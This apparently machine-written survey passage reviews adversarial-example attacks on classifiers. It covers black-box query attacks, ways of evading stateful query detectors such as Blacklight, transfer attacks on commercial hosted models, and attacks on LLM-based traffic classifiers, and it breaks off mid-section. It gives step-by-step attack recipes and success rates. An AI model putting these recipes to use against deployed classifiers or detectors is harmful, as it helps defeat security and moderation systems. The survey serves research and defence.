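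*ZOO* (2017) introduced an attack that avoids computing the full gradient by estimating the slope for 128 randomly chosen values at each step and updating only those. It uses Carlini and Wagner's penalty, with the logarithms of the output probabilities in place of the hidden logits. It also searches for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to cover the image, which cuts the number of unknowns for Inception v3 from 268,203 to 3,072. The attack changed the label of 88.9% of 150 ImageNet images, with up to 384,000 queries for each. The average change was about three times as large, in the ℓ2 norm, as that of the white-box attack.

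Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measure the slope along random directions instead. Each direction u changes every pixel by a small random amount, and the attack takes a weighted average of the directions:

gradient of F ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [F(x + σu_i) − F(x − σu_i)] · u_i

F is the score the attacker wants to raise, n is the number of directions and σ sets the size of the shift. The attacker then runs PGD with the sign of the result in place of the true gradient's sign.

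The gradient estimate is crude when the number of directions n is much smaller than the number of pixel values d. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is then about √(n/d), where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. For 50 directions and 150,528 pixel values, the cosine is about 0.02, so most of each step is noise. But random noise barely affects the loss, so many steps can still add up to a successful attack.

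Ilyas and colleagues also adapted the method to models that return less information. If the model returns a score only for its top class, the attack can't start from the original image, because the model would not return the target class's score. The attack starts instead from an image of the target class and alternates between moving that image closer to the original and raising the target's score. If the model returns no scores, the attack constructs a score by sending many noisy copies of the current image and counting how often the model returns the target label, so each measurement takes many queries instead of one.

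### Random search

An attacker can also try changes without using the gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that picks a random direction from a fixed set and either adds it to the image or subtracts it, using the model's confidence scores to guide the search. The attack takes fewer than 20 lines of code.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, made random search much more efficient. Successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually change almost every value by the full ε, so their attack considers only changes of +ε and −ε:

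1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with its colour channels shifted up or down by ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position and choose +ε or −ε for each colour channel inside it.
3. Query the model, and keep the square if the correct class's lead over its strongest rival has shrunk.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Squares work well because convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, apply small square filters across the picture. A square block of changed pixels completely fills more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. On one network, the full method took 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for a version that scattered the same number of changed pixels at random. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query,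 so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the images.

Square Attack is the black-box attack in AutoAttack. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on an MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The model's hidden gradients weaken PGD under an ℓ2 budget. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, the model's accuracy was 36% against PGD, even after 100 random restarts, and 2.4% against Square Attack.

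*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) extends random search to visible changes by painting thin coloured rectangles onto the image. The attack tries 25 random strokes, keeps the one that lowers the correct class's score the most, and repeats. Once the strokes cover a set share of the image, it tries to replace them one at a time. About 20 strokes of 24 by 2 pixels cover 2% of an image.

At that setting, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack changed the labels of 98.4% of ImageNet images on ResNet-50, 100% on VGG-16 and 95.2% on ViT-B/16, a transformer. Targeted attacks succeeded less often, at rates of 43%, 80% and 71%. The attack applies the 2% limit to the average coverage over a batch of images, so individual images can exceed it. The attack also doesn't limit how much a covered pixel can change, so these results can't be compared directly with those for small ℓ∞ budgets.

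### Walking along the boundary with labels only

A label gives the attacker much less to work with, because small changes to a typical image don't alter it at all. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, got round this by working backwards. Their Boundary Attack starts from an input that already has a wrong label and brings it closer to the valid one:

1. Start from random noise that the model mislabels or, for a targeted attack, from an image of the target class.
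2. Take a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original image the same.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new point if its label is wrong, and otherwise go back.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. Near a flat part of the decision boundary, about half the sideways steps should leave the input misclassified. If far fewer do, the steps are too long, so the attack shortens them.

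On ResNet-50 the attack's final changes were slightly smaller than those of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, but the search took about 1.2 million queries per image. An attacker who only needs a convincing picture can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries the image clearly looked like a cat to people, but the model still labelled it a Dalmatian. The attack also defeated defensive distillation. On two commercial services that recognise brands and celebrities, it mostly needed much larger changes, which left slightly visible noise in some of the pictures.

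Boundary Attack throws away the steps that fail, although a failed step also carries information. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both outcomes. Their attack first finds a point on the boundary by binary search between the original image and a mislabelled one. It then sends slightly shifted copies of that point and computes

direction ≈ average of φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

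where u_b is a random direction, δ is the size of the shift, and φ is +1 if the copy gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the right one. If copies shifted one way tend to keep the wrong label and copies shifted the other way tend to lose it, the average points deeper into the wrong class. The attack takes a step in that direction, then searches back towards the original until it reaches the boundary again, now at a closer point. This works only near the boundary, since anywhere else all the copies would get the same label. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), the number of copies grows with the square root of the step number, so later steps cost more. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump does better than Boundary Attack on MNIST defences when both get the same number of queries.

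Other label-only attacks search for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. Measuring the distance in each direction takes a binary search. *ADBA* (2024) avoids this by testing two directions at the same distance. If only one of them changes the label, the boundary is nearer in that direction. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) and *GuidedRay* (2026) continue this line of work, the latter for targeted attacks.

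The best method depends partly on the goal. Suya and colleagues find that estimating the gradient tends to work better when the attacker wants the smallest possible change, while gradient-free search tends to work better within a fixed budget, especially in the ℓ∞ norm. Gradient-free methods also suit decision trees.

### Starting from a surrogate

Hybrid attacks save queries by first computing a sample on a surrogate model and sending it to the target. If the sample fails, the attacker can start a query attack from it, or favour directions close to the surrogate's gradient when choosing what to try next. Chen and colleagues describe a version of Boundary Attack that favours such directions and needs far fewer queries.

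Even a mediocre surrogate can help. If its gradient has a cosine of just 0.1 with the target's gradient, then by the cosine formula the attacker would need about 1,500 random directions, or 3,000 queries, at every step to get an equally good estimate without it.

Suya and colleagues also describe attacks that use the target's answers to retrain the surrogate, and others that use them to decide how much weight to give each of several surrogates. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogates against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose models and full list of labels the attackers did not know. The attack changed the top label on 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that such query counts leave out the work of training the surrogates, although an attacker who downloads public models avoids most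 of it.

### What the queries cost

The table compares attacks on ImageNet images. The ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 is about 13 brightness levels out of 255.

| Attack | What the model returns | Target model and goal | Budget | Success rate | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | Inception v3, targeted | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | Inception v3, targeted | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) |
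| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label | Inception v3, targeted | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 90% | 2.7 million (median) |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | All scores | Inception v3, untargeted | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.7% | 197 (average) |
| Gupta and colleagues | All scores | ResNet-50, untargeted | About 2% of area | 98.4% | 796 (average) |
| Gupta and colleagues | All scores | ResNet-50, targeted | About 2% of area | 43.0% | 7,544 (average) |
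| *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* | Top labels | Google Cloud Vision, untargeted | ℓ∞, 12 levels | 91% | 2.9 (average) |

The averages follow different rules. Andriushchenko and colleagues count only successful attacks, while Gupta and colleagues count each failure as the full 10,000 queries.

The cost of these queries depends on the service. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image-moderation service that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018. At that price, their median label-only attack would cost about $6,500 per image, their attack with full scores about $28, and Square Attack about 50 cents. Rate limits are a weaker obstacle. Google's service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, according to Chen and colleagues, so even 2.7 million queries would take only about 25 hours. Hiding the scores makes an attack considerably more expensive, but not impossible.

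### Can a service detect the queries?

Most query attacks send long runs of nearly identical inputs, which ordinary users rarely do. In stateful detection, the service records past queries and flags new ones that are too similar to them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reviews several such systems. One early detector compared queries only within each account, so an attacker could avoid it by opening more accounts. A later one, Blacklight, converts small pieces of every query into short codes called hashes and compares them with a database that covers all users.

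Detecting attacks by query similarity alone is unreliable against an attacker who expects it. One attack, OARS, adds random changes to its queries so that they look less alike. The defender can respond by flagging weaker similarities, but this produces more false alarms, since frames from a security camera are also nearly identical. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight more simply, by altering the queries so that the hashes no longer matched even though the images remained close.

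Lee and colleagues' detector adds secret randomness to the hashing and also checks how the model's scores change over time. An attack chooses each query based on earlier answers, so its scores should follow a pattern. Lee and colleagues expect ordinary video frames not to show this pattern, though a slowly changing scene could presumably produce something similar. In their tests, the detector caught up to 100% of attacks, including Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Square Attack, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%. Earlier detectors caught up to 97%, with a false-alarm rate of at most 42%.

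Even a 6% false alarm rate may be too high for a busy service. If one sequence of queries in a thousand came from an attacker, there could be about 60 false alarms for every real attack. The detector also withstood OARS, but OARS predates it, and an attack designed for this detector may do better. Hybrid attacks can succeed after three queries, which leaves any detector very little to compare.

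## Can a sample made on one learning algorithm fool a different one?

Samples transfer between learning algorithms, but the success rate ranges from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the pair. Transfer matters to an attacker who doesn't know what kind of model a service runs and has to make samples on a surrogate model. Most early tests of transfer used a neural network as the source model, the target model or both. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) compared a wider range of algorithms and attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, using surrogates trained on those models' outputs.

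### Transfer among five learning algorithms

The study covered neural networks, logistic regression, linear support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that turns its scores into probabilities. A linear support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes. Nearest neighbours requires no training. Papernot and colleagues used the version that gives a new input the label of the most similar training example.

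All the models classified MNIST digits. FGSM produced the samples for neural networks and logistic regression, and the other three algorithms needed methods of their own:

- **Support vector machine:** The attack subtracts ε · w/‖w‖ from the input, where w is the list of weights for the correct class.
- **Nearest neighbours:** There is no useful gradient, so the attack replaces the single nearest example with a weighted average over all training examples, in which an example at distance d has weight e^(−d²), and applies FGSM to this smooth version.
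- **Decision tree:** The attack looks for a nearby leaf with a different label and changes only the features that the tree tests on the way there.

The first experiment measured transfer between models that used the same algorithm. For each algorithm, Papernot and colleagues split the 50,000 training images into five sets of 10,000 and trained one model on each set. They made 10,000 samples on each model and ran them on the other four. Logistic regression models mislabelled more than 94% of each other's samples, and neural networks at least 49%. The other three algorithms were less vulnerable to samples made on the same algorithm. These rates, like all the others in the study, include images that the target model would have mislabelled without an attack.

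For transfer between algorithms, the study used one model of each kind, trained on all 50,000 images. FGSM had a budget of 0.25. The results varied a great deal:

- The decision tree mislabelled between 47% and 89% of samples, depending on the model they came from.
- The neural network mislabelled between 0.8% and 38%.
- An ensemble, in which all five models voted on the label, mislabelled up to 44%.

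Samples made on logistic regression transferred especially well. The support vector machine mislabelled 91% of them and the decision tree 87%. They also fooled the ensemble most often, so combining different algorithms gave only partial protection.

The comparison has three weaknesses. It includes each model's results on its own samples, so the highest figure in a range may not represent transfer. The models also shared the same training images, which an outside attacker could rarely arrange. Finally, perturbations in the samples made on the decision tree averaged about 1%, measured by the total change across all pixels, compared with 11.5% for the others, because the tree attack has no setting that makes its changes larger. Low transfer from the tree may therefore reflect the small changes more than the choice of algorithm.

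The budget of 0.25 is also large. It lets every pixel change by about 64 brightness levels out of 255, whereas the ImageNet attacks described earlier mostly used between 4 and 16. The digits remain legible, but the changes are easy to see. Papernot and colleagues don't report how often random noise of the same size would have changed the labels. Noise changed many labels in Naseer and colleagues' experiments, so some of the errors here may have little to do with the surrogate.

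### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

An attacker without the target's training data can build a surrogate by querying the target. Papernot and colleagues improved a method from earlier work on neural networks:

1. Collect a few realistic inputs and query the target for their labels. The study used 100 digits from the MNIST test set.
2. Train a surrogate on these inputs and labels.
3. Make a new input from each existing one by taking a small step along the sign of the surrogate's gradient.
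4. Query the target for the labels of the new inputs, add them to the training set, train a new surrogate and return to step 3.

The third step uses the formula

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇F_y(x))

where y is the label that the target gave to x, F_y is the surrogate's output for that label, and λ is the step size, 0.1 in these experiments. The new inputs don't have to fool anything. They are there to show how the target behaves in the directions to which the surrogate is most sensitive, and so where the surrogate needs correcting.

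Each round doubles the training set, so 100 inputs become 800 after three rounds. Six rounds take 6,400 queries and ten take 102,400. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues doubled the set for three rounds, then generated new inputs from only 400 randomly chosen ones per round. With this limit, ten rounds take 100 × 2³ + 400 × 7 = 3,600 queries.

A second refinement reverses the direction of the step every three rounds. The table shows how often the resulting surrogates gave the same label as the target on the MNIST test set. Random guesses among the ten digits would match the target about 10% of the time.

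| Surrogate | Neural network target | Logistic regression target | Support vector machine target | Decision tree target | Nearest neighbours target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, basic method | 78% | 82% | 80% | 63% | 82% |
| Neural network, reversed steps | 89% | 89% | 84% | 61% | 86% |
| Neural network, reversed steps and sampling | 83% | 83% | 77% | 49% | 82% |
| Logistic regression, basic method | 65% | 72% | 72% | 38% | 71% |
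| Logistic regression, reversed steps | 69% | 84% | 82% | 34% | 71% |
| Logistic regression, reversed steps and sampling | 68% | 79% | 79% | 42% | 71% |

Reversing the steps improved the surrogates' match with every target except the decision tree, which neither kind of surrogate copied well. Sampling usually lowered the match by a few percentage points but reduced the number of queries by about 96%. Support vector machines made poor surrogates, matching 80% of another support vector machine's labels but only 12% of those from a neural network or logistic regression.

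As a surrogate, logistic regression usually matches the target model less closely, but it takes little compute to train, and with the basic method it stopped improving after four rounds, or 1,600 queries.

### The attacks on Amazon and Google

For the final test, Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training set to Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services, which automatically trained classifiers and hosted them. The targets were therefore the researchers' own digit classifiers, not products sold by either company. Both classified about 92% of ordinary digits correctly. The attack used only the labels they predicted, although Amazon's service also offered confidence scores.

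The table shows what share of 10,000 adversarial samples each service mislabelled. The samples were made with FGSM at a budget of 0.3. The runs with 2,000 queries used both refinements, and the others used neither.

| Surrogate | Queries | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Neural network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| Logistic regression | 2,000 | 95.83% | 97.72% |
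| Neural network | 2,000 | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |

The services' ordinary errors don't explain these results. Without an attack, the services mislabelled about 8% of the digits. Even if all of those digits were also mislabelled under attack, the attack with 800 queries and a logistic regression surrogate still fooled Amazon's model on 96% of the digits it had originally classified correctly, and Google's on 88%.

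The attack also uses very few queries per sample. Once the surrogate is ready, the attacker can make any number of samples without querying the target again, so 800 queries for 10,000 samples is 0.08 queries each. Square Attack averaged 197 queries per image on ImageNet, but the comparison favors the surrogate method, which was tested on digits, a much easier task, with a budget six times as large.

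The headline figure for Amazon is weak evidence of transfer between algorithms, because the best surrogate at 800 queries used logistic regression and, according to Amazon's documentation, so did the service. The neural network surrogate is a better test, and its samples fooled Amazon's model 87% of the time with 800 queries and 97% with 6,400. Google had not disclosed its algorithm, but its model was about as accurate as Amazon's, so it may also have been a simple one, as Papernot and colleagues suspected. In their own comparison, the hardest model to fool was a neural network, and there is no sign that either service used one.

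Adversarial training didn't protect the Google model. Papernot and colleagues added the samples to its training data and had the service train a new classifier. They then trained a new surrogate against it. The new classifier mislabelled 94% of the samples after three rounds of surrogate training and 100% after six.

### Surrogates trained without any queries

An attacker with suitable data does not need to query the target model. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten 8s and 9s. The surrogates learned from the true labels rather than the target's answers. Using separate sets also removes one weakness of the 2016 comparison, in which all the models had the same training images.

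The surrogates were linear and nonlinear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge regression (another linear method) and neural networks. The targets also included random forests. Demontis and colleagues trained a simpler and a more complex version of each, mostly by changing how strongly training penalised large weights. For every kind of surrogate, samples made on the simpler version transferred better on average. Reducing the surrogate's training data to 20%, or 1,180 images, made surprisingly little difference to the simpler surrogates. However, samples made on the simpler models need larger perturbations to succeed.

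The results support the choice of logistic regression in 2016, though Demontis and colleagues recommend using a simple surrogate whatever the algorithm. A later section on the theory of transfer explains why.

Small changes computed on most of the surrogates fooled random forests. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that labelled an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and otherwise as a 9. The smallest brightness above black in these images is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the tree effectively tested whether the pixel was completely black. The attack raised the pixel from 0 to 0.028, about seven brightness levels, and the label changed. An attack with an ℓ2 budget changes nearly every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this in many trees.

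The forests did much better on a second task, detecting malicious Android apps. Each of the 5,000 features recorded whether an app had some property, such as a particular permission. To keep the malware working, the attacker could only add features, and no more than 30 of them. Changing so few features is unlikely to affect enough trees to alter the vote. How easily a forest can be fooled therefore depends heavily on how many features the attacker can change.

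### From neural networks to trees on tabular data

Tables of customer records or network traffic are a more realistic setting than images of digits for testing whether samples transfer between learning algorithms. Boosted trees are often at least as accurate as neural networks on such data, so an attacker who uses gradients to make samples may well have to fool a model without gradients.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested samples made on each of nine models against the others, using data on credit applications, phishing addresses and hospital patients. Their attack first follows the gradient, if the model has one, and then runs a genetic search, which keeps and recombines the most promising samples. The samples must obey rules for the data; for example, a salary can't be negative.

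The table shows results for a random forest, XGBoost (a boosted-tree model) and RLN (a neural network designed for tabular data). Each figure is the percentage of cases in the class of interest that the target model still labels correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Data | Samples made on | Random forest | XGBoost | RLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | No attack | 64.6 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
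| Credit | Random forest | 27.5 | 42.1 | 40.3 |
| Credit | XGBoost | 39.2 | 10.3 | 30.3 |
| Credit | RLN | 7.8 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Phishing | No attack | 95.9 | 97.4 | 94.4 |
| Phishing | Random forest | 48.3 | 63.0 | 77.8 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 78.8 | 16.3 | 79.2 |
| Phishing | RLN | 76.3 | 57.0 | 10.6 |
| Hospital | No attack | 49.3 | 80.4 | 77.5 |
| Hospital | Random forest | 11.0 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
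| Hospital | XGBoost | 33.6 | 35.7 | 76.4 |
| Hospital | RLN | 46.9 | 70.7 | 60.9 |

On the credit data, samples made on the neural network left the random forest with 7.8% accuracy, while samples made by attacking the forest directly left it with 27.5%. The direct attack was probably weaker because a forest has no gradient to follow, so the attack depends entirely on the search. On the hospital data, samples from the same neural network barely affected the forest, but samples from TabNet, another network in the study, reduced its accuracy from 49.3% to 11.9%.

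The dataset seems to matter as much as the pair of algorithms. On the credit data, the STG network was hard to fool with samples from any surrogate. Its score never fell below 59.8%, compared with 66.0% without an attack. The results support the 2016 claim that samples made on one learning algorithm can fool a very different one, but they don't help an attacker much in predicting whether a particular attempt will work.

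Some of the more dramatic figures for random forests come from less careful tests. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that 94% of samples made on a logistic regression model for card fraud also fooled a random forest. That is 34 of 36 samples, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 81% to 99%.

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used a much larger collection of 1.2 million network flows, which are summaries of the traffic between two computers. They made samples on a neural network and ran them on a random forest, whose accuracy fell from 99.98% to about 27% at a budget of 0.01. The neural network still classified 95.5% of flows correctly, so Raj and colleagues recommend it over the forest.

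It is doubtful whether this counts as transfer. The forest mislabelled about 73% of the samples and the surrogate less than 5%, so at least two-thirds of the samples fooled the forest without fooling the model they were made on. The forest appears to be sensitive to small changes in general, like the one that tested for a completely black pixel. Raj and colleagues measure each feature in standard deviations, so the attack moved every feature by only a hundredth of a standard deviation.

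The forest may have been more fragile because its features include the time of each flow and an arbitrary number that stands for the flow's identifier. A forest can reach almost perfect accuracy on recorded traffic by learning when each attack took place, and a slight shift in the time would then be enough to change the label. An attacker also can't shift the identifier by a hundredth of a standard deviation, because no real flow would have the resulting value.

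### From trees to other models

Transfer in the opposite direction, from trees to neural networks, is usually weaker. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) made samples on XGBoost and tested them on LightGBM, another boosted-tree model, and on a neural network. The five datasets have 25 to 83 features each, but the attack could change only the 14 to 27 that the sender of the traffic controls directly, such as the number of packets sent.

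Li estimated the missing gradient in two ways. One adds 0.001 to each feature in turn and measures the change in the loss. The other measures the change along random directions, as Ilyas and colleagues did. The table gives attack success rates averaged over perturbation budgets from 1% to 50% of each feature's range. The rates exclude flows that the target mislabelled before the attack.

| Dataset | LightGBM, one feature at a time | LightGBM, random directions | Neural network, one feature at a time | Neural network, random directions |
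|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 32% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 33% | 51% | 6% | 10% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 48% | 63% | 22% | 33% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 8% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 44% | 60% | 4% | 5% |

The random directions probably did better because their shifts are larger, whereas a shift of 0.001 crosses almost none of a tree's thresholds. The results for the first method may therefore understate how well samples transfer between boosted trees.

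Two models can agree on ordinary inputs and still differ on adversarial ones. On RT-IoT2022, XGBoost and LightGBM gave the same label to 93% of flows, more than on three of the other four datasets, but transfer between them was the lowest of the five. Very close agreement may still help samples transfer. On CIC-IDS-2018, where the models agreed on 98% of flows, an attack that changed the single most damaging feature at each step reached a transfer rate of 63%. This kind of attack transferred worse than the other two attacks in every other test.

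The low rates for the neural network don't show that it is robust. Li attributes them to the difference between the surrogate and the target. In tests by Djilani and colleagues on the phishing data, RLN still recognised 77.8% of cases when the samples came from a random forest, but only 10.6% when it was attacked directly.

Li also tested language models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, which received each flow as a written description and replied with a label. The average success rate of samples made on XGBoost ranged from 29% to 69% across the datasets. The language models were easier to fool than LightGBM on two datasets and harder on one. In a smaller comparison, the average success rate was almost the same whether the surrogate was XGBoost (50.1%), a neural network (49.6%) or logistic regression (50.5%).

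The size of the change made little difference either. On CIC-IDS-2018, the average success rate was 71% at a budget of 0.01 and 76% at 0.5. Perhaps the language models change their answers whenever many numbers in a description change slightly. If so, the direction the surrogate supplies matters less than the success rates suggest. Li's samples are also not real traffic. The attack can produce a fractional number of packets, and Li did not check that the altered flows would still cause harm. Rounding to whole numbers on one dataset left the success rate unchanged at the smallest budget but cut it by about a quarter at the larger ones.

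### How much the attacker's data matter

Demontis and colleagues found that a small sample of suitable data was often enough to train a useful surrogate. Djilani and colleagues' results are less encouraging for the attacker. They tested TabPFNv2, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables. To classify an input, it takes that input together with labelled examples from the real task. Anyone can download the network, so an attacker with some examples of the task immediately has a surrogate.

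In these tests, the surrogate and the target were the same network and differed only in the examples they received. When both had the same examples, samples made on the surrogate reduced the target's score on the credit data from 59.6% to 9.2%. The score fell only to 32.6% when the surrogate had a different set of 10,000 examples from the same source, and to 46.0% when it had a tenth of the target's own examples. On the hospital data, the three scores were much closer together, falling from 70.5% without an attack to 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9%.

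## How well do samples transfer between modern neural networks?

Transfer between modern image classifiers depends mostly on how the attacker makes the sample. Simply repeating the gradient-sign step, as in white-box attacks, produces samples that usually fail on a network of a different design. The best current method fools almost every undefended network if the attacker can change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. It succeeds much less often when the allowed change is smaller or the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

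### The 2026 benchmark

Published success rates for transfer attacks are hard to compare because papers use different networks and baselines. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred attacks under one protocol, using 1,000 images with ImageNet labels. Most tests used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255, in ten steps of 1.6/255, without querying the targets.

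Seven of the targets had no defence. Three were convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four were vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Five more targets had a defence, such as adversarial training or a step that cleans the image before classification. The success rate is the share of samples that a target mislabels.

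### Why plain iteration transfers badly

Samples made with a single gradient-sign step on ResNet-50, the surrogate, fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images, VGG-16 on 54.6% and ViT on 11.9%. Ten smaller steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6%, but VGG-16 on only 36.5% and ViT on 7.5%. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes this pattern as typical: attacks that are stronger on the surrogate tend to transfer less.

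The usual explanation for poor transfer is that the attack overfits to the surrogate, much as a classifier overfits when it learns accidental details of its training data. The attacker adjusts 150,528 brightness values using the gradients of one network, whose loss has many small peaks that other networks don't share. According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), plain iteration moves greedily and ends up on poor local peaks of this kind.

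Single-step samples may also transfer better partly because they change the image more. In the benchmark, the iterative attack moves a pixel by 1.6 levels per step, so the pixel reaches the full 16 levels only if all ten gradients have the same sign. With six steps up and four down, it ends 3.2 levels from where it started. A single large step moves nearly every pixel by the full 16, so it changes the image much more in total, even though both perturbations respect the same ℓ∞ budget. This difference in size could also explain some of the benefit of methods that steady the search.

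### Momentum

Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. The attack keeps a running total g and moves in the direction of its sign:

g_(t+1) = μ · g_t + ∇L(f(x_t), y) / ‖∇L(f(x_t), y)‖₁

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(g_(t+1)) )

The step size α and the projection Π work as in PGD, and μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Dividing each gradient by its ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, gives every step equal weight, so one very steep point can't dominate the total.

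Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradients for one pixel are 3, −1 and 2. Plain iteration moves the pixel up, down and up again. Momentum follows the running totals, which are 3, 2 and 4, so it moves the pixel up all three times. The negative gradient, which might reflect a quirk of the surrogate near that point, no longer reverses the step.

Momentum raised the success rate from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16 and from 7.5% to 14.5% on ViT, without reducing it on the surrogate. Most later attacks, including most of those in the benchmark, build on momentum.

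### Averaging the gradient over nearby and transformed images

Another remedy is to use gradients from several images at each step instead of relying on one. In variance tuning, the attacker samples points x′ near the current image x and computes how far their average gradient differs from the gradient at x:

V(x) = average of ∇L(f(x′), y) − ∇L(f(x), y)

The attack adds V to the current gradient before applying momentum. In Wang and colleagues' form, the two gradients at x cancel, leaving the average gradient over the neighbours. This smooths out bumps narrower than the sampled region. The success rate rose to 70.8% on VGG-16 and 31.9% on ViT.

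Several newer attacks apply the same idea by searching for flat peaks, where the loss stays high for some distance in every direction. One of them, RAP, finds the small shift that weakens the attack most at each step, adds it, and then maximises the loss at the shifted point. The best attack of this type, MEF, reached 95.3% on VGG-16 and 68.4% on ViT.

The attacker can also transform the image before computing the gradient:

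ḡ = (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(T_i(x)), y)

Each T_i is a random transformation, N is the number of copies, and ḡ replaces the ordinary gradient in the momentum formula. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) generalizes this scheme and compares it to data augmentation, in which developers train a classifier on altered copies of its images so that it doesn't overfit. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the same rationale. A network with a resizing step in front is also a slightly different network, so attacking many transformed copies can substitute for attacking many surrogates, and it takes fewer resources.

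The transformations have become more elaborate over time:

- **Resizing and padding:** *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced DIM, which resizes the image at random and pads it back to a fixed size, with a new draw at each step. It reached 71.0% on VGG-16 and 27.5% on ViT.
- **Shifting:** TIM averages over shifted copies. To save time, it computes one gradient and blurs it, which has nearly the same effect. In the benchmark it did no better than momentum alone on VGG-16, but it did better against a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model (32.3%, compared with 13.3%).
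- **Rearranging parts of the image:** BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. It reached 96.8% and 54.3%.
- **Combining transformations with random perturbations:** OPS does both, and had the highest rates of any attack in the benchmark on most undefended targets, with 98.8% on VGG-16 and 90.6% on ViT.

These gains require more computing time. An attack that averages over N copies computes N gradients per step, and the benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients. The newest methods may therefore lead partly because they compute more gradients. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report the computing time.

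### Changing the loss or the surrogate

The final layers of a network turn its internal features into scores for particular labels, and they differ more between networks than the middle layers do. Some attacks therefore replace cross-entropy with a loss on the features in a middle layer. FIA, an influential example, works in three steps:

1. Mask random parts of the image many times, and compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to each feature F_j.
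2. Average these gradients to get a weight w_j, which is large when the feature supports the correct label regardless of which part is missing.
3. Change the image to minimise Σ w_j · F_j(x′).

A later refinement, BFA, is meant to separate features specific to the surrogate from those that other networks probably share. It reached 94.1% on VGG-16 and 52.7% on ViT.

Other attacks alter the surrogate. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its derivative is zero for negative inputs, so no gradient passes through the unit when its input is negative. BPA runs the network normally but uses the derivative of a smoother function when it computes the gradient. It reached 96.9% on VGG-16 and 41.4% on ViT. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (2024) adds random noise to the surrogate's internal features, which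 makes the gradients more varied with almost no extra computation. Its gain was smaller, and it reached 69.5% on VGG-16 and 26.1% on ViT.

DRA retrains the surrogate with the usual classification loss and also adjusts how the surrogate's gradients relate to the distribution of real images. Samples made on the retrained surrogate fooled ViT 75.3% of the time and did unusually well against defences.

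### Using several surrogates

In an ensemble attack, the attacker raises the average loss of several networks at once:

maximise (1/K) · Σ L(f_k(x′), y)

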